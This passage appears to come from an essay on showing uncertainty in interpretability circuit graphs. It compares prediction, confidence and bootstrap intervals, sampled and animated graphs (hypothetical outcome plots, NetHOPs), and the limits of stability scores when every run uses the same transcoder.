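A printed interval is more exact than a dashed line, provided the reader knows what the interval measures. Suppose an arrow has a mean score of 0.10 over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between prompts, and a researcher has drawn 100 bootstrap samples. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the researcher could print at least three different intervals beside the arrow.

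| What the 95% interval covers | Interval |
| --- | --- |
| The score on a single new prompt | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| The mean score over all prompts of this kind | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| The average that more and more bootstrap samples would approach | 0.098 to 0.102 |

The first is a prediction interval and the second is a confidence interval. According to a review, *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), confidence intervals can mislead people more than prediction intervals do. Here a reader who saw "0.08 to 0.12" might think the arrow had a small positive effect on nearly every prompt, although the effect could well be negative on some.

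The third interval is the narrowest and the least useful. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses one of this kind to decide which arrows to keep. It calculates the standard deviation of an arrow's score across the bootstrap samples and divides it by the square root of the number of samples. But that standard deviation already measures the uncertainty of the mean, and dividing it lets a researcher make the interval as narrow as they like by running more bootstrap samples, without testing any new prompts. The interval may still be useful for filtering arrows, but it does not measure the uncertainty of the effect.

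Intervals also take up space, so they are practical for the five or ten arrows that support a claim but would clutter a graph with hundreds. Each interval, however exact, describes only one arrow.

### Several graphs, still or moving

Another approach is to draw several of the circuits that the repeated analysis produced, with every node in the same place. Each drawing will have exactly one of the arrows from A and B if they alternate, and both or neither if they go together. Ten drawings are usually enough to see such a strict pattern in a pair chosen in advance, because independent arrows would alternate in all ten only about once in a thousand times. Rarer circuits are easy to miss, since ten random drawings have a 60% chance of leaving out a circuit found in 5% of runs.

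Showing samples also discourages overconfidence. The review *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) gives examples of trends that are clear in an ordinary chart but disappear among the samples when the uncertainty is high. Similarly, in a set of sampled circuit graphs, a stable arrow would appear in every graph and an unstable one in only some.

The samples can also appear one after another in an animation called a hypothetical outcome plot. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, found that such plots helped people judge how reliably one quantity exceeds another. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, found a similar benefit for judging trends. Both studies used simple charts, which have much less to watch than a graph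 with dozens of arrows.

Zhang, Adar and Hullman (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Probabilistic Graphs with Network Hypothetical Outcome Plots (NetHOPs)*, applied the method to networks. They argue that readers of a static drawing must combine the uncertainty of many lines to judge something like the length of a path, whereas each frame of an animation shows one definite network. Their program keeps the nodes close to fixed positions so that the animation is easier to follow. They asked 51 network experts to estimate properties such as density, shortest paths and clusters. The estimates were within 11% of the correct values on average, and slightly closer when the experts could adjust the layout and speed. The study shows that experts can read uncertainty from an animated network, but it doesn't show that they read it better than from a static drawing.

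For circuit graphs, each frame should be a complete circuit from one run. In their demonstration, Zhang and colleagues decide separately for each line whether it appears in a frame. If someone chose the arrows from A and B this way, both would appear in about a quarter of the frames, even if no run had found them together.

### Doubts that one graph cannot convey

Marks on a single graph can show how often each arrow appeared, how strong it was and how much its score varied. They can't show how all the arrows varied together unless they include enough links and notes to list the possible circuits. Showing that a quite different circuit would fit equally well takes a second graph. For example, a five-arrow circuit does about the same job as the 20-arrow GPT-2 circuit, though the two share only one arrow. Making all 20 arrows fainter would suggest that each is a little doubtful, not that this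 alternative exists.

A stability score covers only the variations in the analysis, so even with many graphs it can't account for a kind of ablation that nobody tried. If every run uses the same transcoder, the same mistake can appear in all of them and give a false arrow a score of 1. Parekh's settings all prune one attribution graph, so comparing them can't reveal an error in that graph. Error nodes show how much the features missed, but not which arrows a better transcoder would have found.

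A researcher has to put these doubts into words. For the alternating arrows, the caption could read: "In all 100 resamples, C had an arrow from either A or B, but not both. All runs used mean ablation and the same transcoder, and nobody has tested either arrow in the original model."
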